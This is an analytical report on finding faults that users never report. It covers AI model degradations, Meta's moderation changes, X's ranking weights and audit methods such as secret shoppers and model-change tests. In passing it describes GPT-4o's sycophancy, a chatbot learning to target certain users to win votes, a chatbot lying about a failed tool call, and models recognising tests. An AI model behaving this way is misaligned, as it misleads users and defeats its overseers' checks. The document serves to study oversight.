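### Complaints without an obvious fault

Users sometimes complain when a developer can find nothing wrong. In August 2024, Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude had become less helpful by saying that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it hadn't changed the model (quoted in Willison, 2024). The complaints may have been mistaken, but Anthropic's later reports show that an initial investigation can miss real faults.

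OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main usage figures showed a problem. The team improved the feedback command to trace each report to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

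They found several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, Codex summarized it and started afresh, and its work got worse with each summary. A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made Codex switch languages mid-sentence.

Users complained that Codex had become slower. Measured response times had improved overall, but in a few of the reported sessions the model was retrying tasks and waiting longer each time. Anyone who checked only the average response time would have dismissed a real fault.

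The same thing nearly happened in May 2026, when users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had got worse. The head of Codex wrote that the team had found nothing conclusive and that "systems are healthy." Altman (2026) added that some such reports mean people have got used to the current level of magic and want more. But later that day, according to a secondary account (Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*), the head of Codex acknowledged that two bugs had been degrading the model for about 48 hours. The status log copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) shows that OpenAI applied a remedy about eight hours after it said it was investigating.

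Altman's explanation may still be right for other complaints. If people expect more as models improve, their complaint thresholds shift too, so complaints can rise even when the service hasn't got worse.

Users need little judgment to spot the most obvious failures. In August 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok reported nonsensical replies caused by a technical glitch while the company said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

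### Comparing the cases

The table below gives the delay from the start of each fault to its first fix, where the dates are known. It includes only faults that were eventually discovered, so it can't show how many others nobody has reported.

| Case | Fault | What tests showed | What users reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | Good results in automated tests and user trials, but some expert testers were uneasy | Absurd praise | About 3 days |
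| Claude, August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | No sign of the decline | Worse, inconsistent answers | 30 days |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Several small faults | Normal usage figures at first; later tests found some of the faults | Declining quality, slow tasks, switches of language | Unknown |
| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | Lower reasoning effort | Slightly less intelligence, much faster replies | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |
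| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | Lost reasoning | No sign of the bug | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out | 15 days |
| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | Limit on the length of comments | No decline at first, then a 3% drop in a broader test | No specific complaint that Anthropic singled out | 4 days |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026 | Two bugs | Systems appeared healthy | Worse performance | About 2 days |

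### How developers use votes and reactions

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still described user votes as an often useful training signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

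Han and colleagues at Meta looked at thumbs-down votes as well as hearts. They found that when the share of thumbs-down votes on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This correlation gives a company a commercial reason to avoid complaints, but it doesn't prove that bad answers drove people away.

The developers chose to train on heart reactions, and their predictor sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. A signal based on praise therefore has much the same bias against correct refusals that Prendergast's theory predicts for one based on complaints.

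Cursor uses feedback fastest. Jackson and colleagues report that it can release a version of Composer trained on users' reactions as often as every five hours, after testing for serious declines. In a live trial, such training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3%. The second figure makes it less likely that Composer merely learned to placate people, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, although they also leave in bugs they don't notice.

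Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is true only if someone notices the attempt. They also expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will give feedback less often but on finished work. Such feedback could expose faults that are invisible in a single edit, but the longer working time also gives the agent more opportunity to make mistakes that the final result doesn't reveal.

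## Deployed platforms: ranking and moderation that rely on user reports

Social media companies relied on user complaints long before chatbot developers did. They have one advantage over chatbot developers, which is that thousands of people may see the same post and any of them can report it, whereas usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. Moderators use these reports to find posts that break the rules, and ranking systems use past reports to predict which posts people will object to.

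### Meta returns partly to fire alarms

Facebook at first relied on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed, according to a November 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released among its correspondence. Staff therefore couldn't remove a harmful post until someone had seen and reported it. Facebook then began using AI to search for violations. By late 2018, it was finding 96% of the nudity it removed before any user reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. The share for hate speech had passed 97% by 2021, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021).

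In January 2025 Meta reversed part of this change. It would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but rely more on user reports for less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains why. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

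At the same time, Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes added layers of review. These changes would have reduced mistakes even without user reports, so Meta's figures can't isolate the effect of relying on them.

Facebook's removals of hateful content fell quickly, to 3.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports 7.4 million for the same quarter of 2024, and a fall in bullying removals from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta also found a smaller share of this content before users reported it. For bullying, that share fell 20% over three quarters, according to Social Media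 Today.

User reports replaced few of the lost removals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared Meta's figures for the six months before and after the change. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while the figure for user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). If the user-report figure counts posts removed after a report, reports made up for less than 3% of the drop in automatic removals.

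Removals fell by nearly 18 million, and some of those would have been mistakes. But if up to two in ten of the original 35 million removals were wrong, mistakes account for at most 7 million of the drop. The rest were presumably posts that broke the old rules, unless people were posting less of such material.

### Fewer mistakes and more violent content

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the share of content views that show rule-breaking material. The company estimates this share by labeling a sample of views (*Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, 2019), so the figure includes posts that nobody reported.

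| Quarter | Bullying on Facebook | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% | US mistakes down by half |
| Q2 2025 | Little change | Higher | US weekly mistakes down by more than 75% |
| Q3 2025 | Higher | 0.19–0.20% | Worldwide, under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram |
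| Q4 2025 | Little change | 0.15–0.16% | Similar, except during a brief bug |
| Q2 2026 | Little change | 0.20–0.21% | Worldwide, about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram |

Data on bullying support Meta's view that little changed. The prevalence of bullying rose slightly after January 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March, but it was still about half the 0.14–0.15% that *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) reported for the third quarter of 2021.

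Violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta gave a different explanation almost every time the figure moved. It attributed the first rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise to those efforts and mentions no other cause. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's large rise mainly to changes in how reviewers label samples. For 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) cites real-world events.

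The figure fell only once in this period, by about a fifth in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to adjustments to the technology that searches for violations. Nudity on Facebook also became less common in early 2026, which Meta attributes to using language models to close gaps in enforcement. Meta does not attribute either decline to more reports from users.

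The fall in mistakes is also hard to interpret, because a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its judgment doesn't improve. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a better measure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. This was about 91% on Facebook by mid-2026, compared with the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate. That is a much smaller improvement than a 75% cut in mistakes suggests. Because Meta calculates precision from a sample of posts it removed, the measure doesn't count harmful posts that it left up.

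Wrongful removals still matter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to press reports that some of these led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

Someone whose post is removed has a strong reason to appeal, but Instagram's own survey suggested that people who have a bad experience very rarely report it. A company that judged its moderation by complaints would therefore hear more about posts it wrongly removed than about posts it wrongly left up. Meta reported a fall in appeals after the change, but appeals would have fallen anyway because there were fewer removals to appeal against.

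User reports can also be wrong. Kevin Chan of Facebook told Canadian members of parliament that when the company made the reporting tool easier to find, some people used it to antagonize people they knew, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Meta would have to check reports carefully to avoid replacing automated mistakes with mistakes caused by malicious users.

### Why the before-and-after comparison is weak

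Bejar, who once led user safety at Facebook, objected to the change as soon as Meta announced it. In *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, Ortutay (2025) quotes him saying that Meta knows a post "will have done most of its harm" before anyone reviews a report.

Prevalence counts views that happen before a post is removed, so it should rise if slow reviews expose many more people to harmful posts. But it weights every view equally. A cruel post about a teenager might reach only 30 classmates, and those 30 views would barely change a measure that covers billions. Prevalence could therefore stay flat while the delay seriously harmed the people the posts were about.

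Meta also narrowed its rules in January 2025. For example, Ortutay reported that it began to allow users to call gay people mentally ill. Prevalence counts only content that breaks the current rules, so it no longer includes posts that Meta has decided to permit, even if just as many people see them.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views show hateful content, and new rules permit a third of it. If hateful content, including the permitted kind, then rises to 13 in every 10,000 views, measured prevalence still falls to about 9 because the permitted third is no longer counted.

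This problem affects hateful conduct most, because Meta rewrote those rules, while bullying and violent content are separate categories. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues more broadly that the figures from before and after January 2025 aren't comparable. It is right about the rules, but it also suggests that Meta finds fewer violations because it searches for fewer. Searching for fewer would reduce removals but not prevalence, which is estimated from a sample that includes views of posts Meta's systems never flagged.

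The prevalence figure for bullying has a different gap. Davis and Bhattacharyya explain that it leaves out cases that can't be identified without a report from the person targeted. A crude insult, for example, might be a joke between friends or part of a campaign of harassment, and an outsider often can't tell which. So although the sample doesn't depend on reports, it omits the harm that is hardest to find without them. If victims became less willing to report bullying, this figure wouldn't show it.

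The labels have changed too. In 2024, before the new policy, better training for reviewers raised the measured rate of violent content, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026 Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with its next report, so part of any later change could come from the new method. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by having reviewers relabel old and new samples under one set of rules.

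### Abuse of members of Congress

CCDH used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

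The number of comments in the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. Per 100,000 comments, threats rose from about 82 to 136 and targeted hate from about 314 to at least 536, while bullying stayed at about 713. The number of threats therefore rose fourfold, but the rate rose by about two-thirds. Politicians still received all 7,600 threats, but the rate is a better guide to whether moderation got worse.

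Even the rates don't isolate the policy's effect, because a presidential election fell in the first period and a new administration took office in the second. The classification was also only about 79% accurate. The Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress on Facebook, according to The Jerusalem Post, but its data covered only January to early April 2025.

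Meta replied to CCDH that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as AFP reported in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both findings could be true, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments CCDH highlighted disappeared shortly before the study came out. If Meta removed them, it was responding to an organization with the time and money to analyze millions of comments, which most victims of abuse don't have.

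These figures are moderate evidence that Facebook left up more harmful material after it began waiting for user reports. They don't show a system learning to stay below a complaint threshold. Meta's managers openly chose the new policy to reduce a different kind of error.

### How X turns predicted reports into a score

A ranking system can use complaints without anyone reviewing them. For every post it might show, X's system predicts how likely a particular reader is to like it, reply, report it, block the author and so on. It then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

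score = sum of (weight × predicted probability).

Actions that suggest the reader dislikes the post have negative weights, so a high chance of a report pushes the post down her feed.

X, then called Twitter, first published its ranking weights in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that if a retweet counted as 1, a like counted as 0.5, a reply as 27, and a reply that the author answered as 75. A report counted as −369, and milder negative feedback, such as asking to see less from an author, as −74. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the company changed the weights soon after the release.

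X published new code in 2026, at first without the weights, according to PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them*. A later version includes them. It combines about sixty predictions and still gives a like a weight of 0.5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Social Media Today lists the negative weights as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for a "not interested" click and −31 for a block. A report predicted with certainty would therefore cancel 468 likes predicted with certainty, compared with 738 under the first 2023 weights.

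Here is an invented post scored with the 2026 weights. The example leaves out the other predictions, such as replies and shares.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.5 | +0.1000 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43 | −0.0430 |
| Mute | 0.02% | −59 | −0.0118 |
| Block | 0.02% | −31 | −0.0062 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.0234 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.0156** |

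If the chance of a report doubles to 0.02%, the total falls to −0.0078. One more expected report per 10,000 readers has the same effect as almost 470 fewer likes. The system has to predict reports accurately even though they are very rare, because a tiny error in the estimated chance of a report can outweigh a large difference in likes.

The formula has no action threshold, so a post gains no special advantage from being just below some number of reports. But a post that many people love can score well even if some people report it.

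A false story that readers believe would lose no points. If they like it as often as the post in the table and nobody objects, it scores 0.1, more than six times that post's score.

Because the system makes a separate prediction for each reader, it can also distinguish likely complainers from other readers. Suppose a post reveals a woman's home address. The system might rank it low for her friends, who would report it, and high for people who dislike her and would not. Reports would fall, as they did in the worked example on neglect, but the post would do as much damage as before. The same sorting is useful for posts that merely annoy some readers, because those readers see fewer of them.

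It is hard to judge from the code how often the harmful version happens on X. The published weights don't show how accurately the system predicts reports, and according to the anonymous guide *What's missing*, X hasn't released the live parameters of the model that makes the predictions. To find out, someone would need to take posts that independent reviewers have judged harmful and compare how often X shows them to users who are likely to complain and to users who aren't.

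### Content near the line

Zuckerberg's 2018 note describes something that looks more like settling at a threshold, though the threshold is the line at which Facebook prohibits a post, not the point at which people complain. Facebook's research suggested that posts closer to this line got more engagement on average, even when people said afterwards that they didn't like the posts. Facebook found this pattern in almost every category, including revealing photos and posts that were offensive but didn't count as hate speech.

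Zuckerberg argued that moving the line wouldn't help, because the pattern seemed to exist wherever Facebook drew it. His remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line.

A small invented example shows how this changes an author's incentives. Let *p* be how provocative a post is, with a ban on anything above 8, and suppose each viewer's engagement is proportional to *p*. If Facebook shows every permitted post to the same number of people, the author does best just below 8. Lowering the limit to 6 would only move the best choice to just below 6. If the audience instead shrinks steadily to zero as *p* approaches 8, total engagement is proportional to

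*p* × (1 − *p*/8),

which is highest at *p* = 4. The author now has no reason to go near the line. But Facebook needs a system that recognizes borderline posts without waiting for reports, because many readers enjoy them.

The engagement pattern doesn't show whether anyone moved toward the line. If people react more to provocative posts, the most engaging posts that remain will be those just inside the line, wherever Facebook draws it, because Facebook removes everything beyond it. The pattern would appear even if no author had changed what they wrote and the ranking system had treated every post alike.

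To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to count posts and views separately. If Facebook moved the line and the same authors began writing posts just inside the new one, the authors would be responding. If their posts stayed the same but those near the line got a larger share of views, the ranking system would be responding. A chronological feed would be a useful comparison because it doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement. Facebook could also limit the reach of borderline posts for a random group of authors and see whether that group began to write differently. Zuckerberg reported progress with his remedy but no results that distinguish changes in what authors write from the effects of ranking.

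Some users change their comments when they learn where the threshold is. Instagram warns people whose comments could amount to bullying, and Davis and Bhattacharyya report that users edited or deleted the comment about half the time. They don't give separate figures for editing and deleting, or say how much milder the edited comments were. The drafts would help show whether people were aiming to stay just below the threshold, because if they were, many of the edited comments would be just mild enough to avoid a second warning.

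The comments CCDH collected can't settle the question either. If CCDH could collect only comments that were still online, its sample from before January 2025 lacks many that Meta had removed. The later increase in threats could then be due to people writing more of them, Meta leaving more of them up, or both.

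## Ways to find neglect that nobody reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate could count threats against politicians whether or not anyone had reported them, because the comments were public. Most chatbot conversations are private, so an overseer who wants to know about unreported neglect has to search for it. There are five main ways to do this.

| Design | What it can find | What it costs | How it fails |
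|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of cases without complaints | Any fault that appears in the records | Inspectors' time, especially for rare faults | The records are incomplete, or inspectors miss the fault |
| Secret shoppers (test users who pose as real ones, with problems the overseer has chosen) | Faults that a real user might not recognize | Staff time to invent and run the tests | Testers check only for problems they thought of, and the system may recognize a test |
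| Surveys of all users | Problems that people noticed but didn't report | Users' time and patience | Nobody mentions a problem they didn't notice, and many people don't answer |
| Follow-up of later outcomes | Harm that appears after the conversation ends | Long waits, and permission to connect records | Other causes affect the outcome, and many users never come back |
| Repeated tests of the served model | Changes the provider didn't announce | Often less than a dollar a year per model | A test can't tell whether a change is bad, and misses faults that were always there |

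### How many cases to audit

Auditing cases that drew no complaint gives Prendergast's official a reason not to placate her clients. If the sample is large enough, the overseer can also use it to estimate how much is going wrong.

Suppose a share *p* of all cases has a certain fault, and inspectors never miss it. The chance that *n* random cases are all free of the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one example, the overseer needs

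(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A fault in 1% of cases therefore takes 299 audits, and a fault in 0.1% takes 2,995. A good approximation is 3 ÷ *p*.

By the same calculation, if inspectors find nothing wrong in 299 cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that the fault affects no more than 1% of cases. In a service with a million cases, that could still mean as many as 10,000 failures. Estimating how common a fault is also takes many more audits than finding one instance of it. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points either way, the overseer needs about 9,500 audits.

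An audit of the Los Angeles police gang unit shows how much complaints can miss. The police commission's inspector general reviewed 300 traffic stops the unit recorded in 2023. According to LAist's *What LAPD requires during stops* (2026), officers did not activate body cameras properly in about 28% of encounters and did not get consent in about 20%. If the 28% applies to all 300 stops, the sample alone contained about 84 camera violations. Over the whole year, the department upheld 28 complaints about the unit's use of body cameras and its searches.

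The sample came from stops that officers had recorded, so it couldn't include any they hadn't reported. Inspectors searched more than 10,000 videos for unreported stops and found six. A developer who samples from logs has the same problem if the logs leave out some failures, as Cursor's training data once did.

The results also took until September 2026 to reach a public meeting. Department representatives said that training had improved and complaints had fallen since 2023, but the drop in complaints doesn't show whether violations also fell.

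### Neglect of a small group

A random sample consists mostly of common cases. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are in Welsh, and it fails in 10% of those and in no others, so the fault affects 0.2% of all conversations. An audit of 299 random conversations would include about six in Welsh and have only a 45% chance of finding a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take an audit of 1,497 conversations.

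If the overseer samples Welsh conversations separately, 29 are enough. Even if it doesn't know which of 20 groups the chatbot neglects, it still needs only 580 conversations, 29 from each group. To estimate the overall rate from this sample, it weights each group's rate by the group's share of all conversations.

However, the overseer has to choose the groups in advance. In the 2024 experiments with simulated votes, a chatbot learned to target users whose notes mentioned that they liked red, and few auditors would think to sort conversations by that trait.

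The rate of real faults varies a lot between groups of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. For a 95% chance of finding an example, an auditor would need 36 conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but at least 299 about software development.

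The sample size an auditor needs also depends on whether they sample users or messages. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's figure for messages, which is only 0.01%. To be 95% sure of finding an example, an auditor would need about 4,300 random users or nearly 30,000 random messages, although reading a user's whole week takes longer than reading one message.

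### Sampling chatbot conversations by the million

AI inspectors have made much larger samples practical. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. The grades were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

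About 1,100 of these conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether or not they did. An audit of 299 conversations would have had about a 20% chance of including at least one of them.

OpenAI has used real conversations to test models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and inspected the result. They argue that ordinary safety tests give little information about how often a fault will occur, because the prompts are unrepresentative and models can usually recognize them as tests.

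OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way and tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior. One was lying about tools, as the chatbot did in the flight example. Because the method replays only one response, it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone and may miss faults that build up slowly.

Users' reactions can help auditors decide where to look. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. If a fault affected 1% of ordinary conversations and 2% of these, an auditor would need to check 149 conversations instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But users don't get annoyed by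 failures they haven't noticed, so this search can't replace a random sample.

OpenAI says it uses sentiment only to start the search, not as a training target. That should make the model less likely to learn to keep users cheerful while failing them.

Harmful conversations are also easier to define than lazy ones. Sharma and colleagues' categories don't cover a chatbot that checks one source when it should check three. OpenAI says its replay method could measure any property of a deployed model, so in principle it could measure this kind of neglect.

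### Secret shoppers and ghost networks

US health insurers publish directories of the doctors and therapists their plans cover. Many listings are wrong or lead to someone who isn't taking patients. Critics call such directories "ghost networks." A patient who gets no answer may assume she was unlucky and try the next name.

Secret shoppers can find a pattern of unreported neglect by making many calls. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health listings from 12 Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance mostly for older Americans. They asked for an appointment for an older relative with depression (Asser, 2023, *Medicare Advantage Riddled With Ghost Networks*). A third of the listings were inaccurate, and the callers could make appointments with only 18% of the specialists (Bailey, *Medicare Advantage Provider Directories Are Inaccurate, Study Finds*).

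Ten calls per plan are enough to reveal a general problem but too few to rank the plans. If every plan had a true success rate of 18%, about one in seven would score zero out of ten by chance.

New York's attorney general ran a similar test of 13 health plans, with at least 20 providers for each. Gothamist's *NY attorney general says insurers posting inaccurate ‘ghost networks’* reports that 14% of calls led to an appointment offer. The rate ranged from zero for one insurer's providers around Albany to 35% for another's in New York City.

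The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Mental Health Survey Report* describes a much larger effort, in which callers looked up 8,306 counselors randomly selected from 31,108. The state's *PA ACA Secret Shopper Survey* found a wrong phone number, specialty or network status in almost half of calls. It also found that between 5% and 25% of simulated patients, depending on the measure, had much more trouble than the average patient, which an overseer who looked only at averages would miss.

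Complaints gave regulators a much weaker signal. *Assessment of Perceptions of Mental Health vs Medical Health Plan Networks* notes that states often rely on consumers to report inadequate networks, although few people file formal complaints. ProPublica reports that California received hundreds of complaints about provider listings after a law against ghost networks took effect in 2016, but had fined only one plan for inaccurate mental health listings, and the fine was $7,500.

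California had only a few hundred complaints despite its size, but callers in other states failed to get an appointment more than 80% of the time, so few complaints may not mean the problem is rare. These figures can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because they cover different states and kinds of plan, and one bad listing may frustrate many patients. California also seems to have a high action threshold, since the complaints people did make led to almost no fines.

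Insurers can make this kind of checking harder. The Quality Institute's *CMHM Secret Shopper Study* (2026) in New Jersey ended up covering only one insurer, Horizon. Aetna's terms prohibited using its directory for certain kinds of outside review, and researchers couldn't get the data in a usable format.

A chatbot developer can run the same kind of test by connecting the chatbot to a booking tool that always fails and checking whether it admits the failure. The tester knows that every booking failed, so she can spot a false claim of success even if it sounds confident.

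### Asking users, and checking what happened later

A survey can reach people who never call a regulator. The study of plan networks found that people with private insurance were more likely to call their mental health network inadequate than their medical one. It treats this as a possible sign of a poor network, not proof, because patients may not know why nobody called them back. The Instagram survey also found far more bad experiences than user reports showed.

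Insurers could also use their own records to find ghost listings without help from patients. The same study suggests checking whether each listed practitioner has submitted a mental health claim in the past six months. A therapist with no recent claims probably isn't treating the plan's members, though one with many claims may have no room for new patients.

Chatbot users can change their judgment of a response once they see how things turn out. In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data, the thumbs-up rate was above the baseline for potentially disempowering conversations, but well below it when the conversation showed that the user had already acted and regretted it.

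Users don't always come to regret the conversation, though. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-ups than the baseline, and most of those users indicated that they still believed them. Asking them again later might only have confirmed the first rating. A better follow-up checks an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a booking exists.

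Tracing outcomes is also difficult. Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of ordinary Claude conversations, which they consider a lower bound. Privacy rules limited them to examining one conversation at a time, and a user who regrets sending a message rarely comes back to tell the chatbot.

### Testing a model for silent changes

Many companies use a model through an endpoint, an online address that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. The provider can compress the model or replace it with a cheaper one, and customers may not notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 endpoints with answers from the Llama models Meta released. At 11 endpoints, the pattern of answers differed from the released model's.

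Newer tests cost so little that anyone can run them continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the letter "x" every hour and asked for a one-token reply. Some endpoints also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages across two consecutive sets of 24 requests and looks for unusually large shifts.

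The test found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints over more than four months. Hourly testing would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it regularly made changes.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the text of the answer.

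The test used prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally starts its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can make it settle on one of them. An unchanged model will also give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so to avoid false alarms the test used up to five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

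Eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Small tests like these can miss a fault that affects only some requests. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, it sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If every request was equally likely to be misrouted, a daily test of 15 requests would have included no misrouted requests on 89% of days.

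*API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a test for whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely each of 200 answers is. An honest provider's settings may make all the answers slightly more unlikely, so the test first corrects for any shift that the whole batch shares. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

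The test in *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated the same way, never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. But the *API-TAIL* test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the advertised model's previous version. The method works only if the tester can get a copy of the advertised model, which rules out testing ChatGPT from outside OpenAI or Claude from outside Anthropic.

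These tests detect that a model has changed, but they can't distinguish neglect from an improvement or a safety fix. They will never flag a model that has given low-effort answers since its release. Tests of the first word can miss changes that only make answers shorter, although Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare. An alert is best used as a reason to audit answer quality.

### Estimating hidden cases from complaints

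An overseer who knows the reporting rate can estimate the number of bad cases from complaints alone. Forty complaints imply 1,000 cases at a reporting rate of 4% (40 ÷ 0.04), and 4,000 at a rate of 1%. Random variation in the number of complaints could put either estimate off by about a third, but uncertainty about the reporting rate matters much more.

Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem learning from positive and unlabeled data. Here a "positive" is a bad case, a complaint labels it as one, and cases without complaints are unlabeled. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) points out that an unlabeled case may be a true negative or a positive that was never labeled.

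The simplest methods assume that every bad case has the same chance, *c*, of drawing a complaint. Then

chance that a case is bad = chance that it draws a complaint ÷ *c*.

A developer could train a model to predict the probability that a conversation draws a complaint, then divide that by *c*, the share of bad conversations that draw complaints. If 2% of conversations about tax draw complaints and *c* is 4%, about half of the tax conversations went badly.

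Complaints alone aren't enough to estimate *c*, the share of bad cases that draw complaints. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that few labels could mean either that bad cases are rare or that people seldom label them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that inspecting a small random sample can settle which. If such an audit finds that 1% of cases are bad, and 0.04% of all cases draw complaints, then *c* is 4%.

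Sometimes duplicate reports can take the place of an audit. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used them to study reports of damaged street trees in New York. The first report shows that a problem exists. Any further reports before an inspector arrives show how quickly people report such problems, so

reporting rate = further reports ÷ total waiting time after the first report.

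For example, suppose 100 damaged trees each wait ten days for an inspector after the first report and draw 50 further reports between them. That is 0.05 reports per tree per day, so the first report takes 20 days to arrive on average. If a similar problem disappears after ten days, perhaps because neighbors clear a fallen branch, there is a 61% chance that nobody reports it.

In New York, the estimated delay before the first report of one type of hazard was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a type of root or sidewalk problem, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Neighborhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster, but the areas that reported faster had slightly fewer reported problems per tree. Counting reported problems would therefore have been a poor way to find where people underreport.

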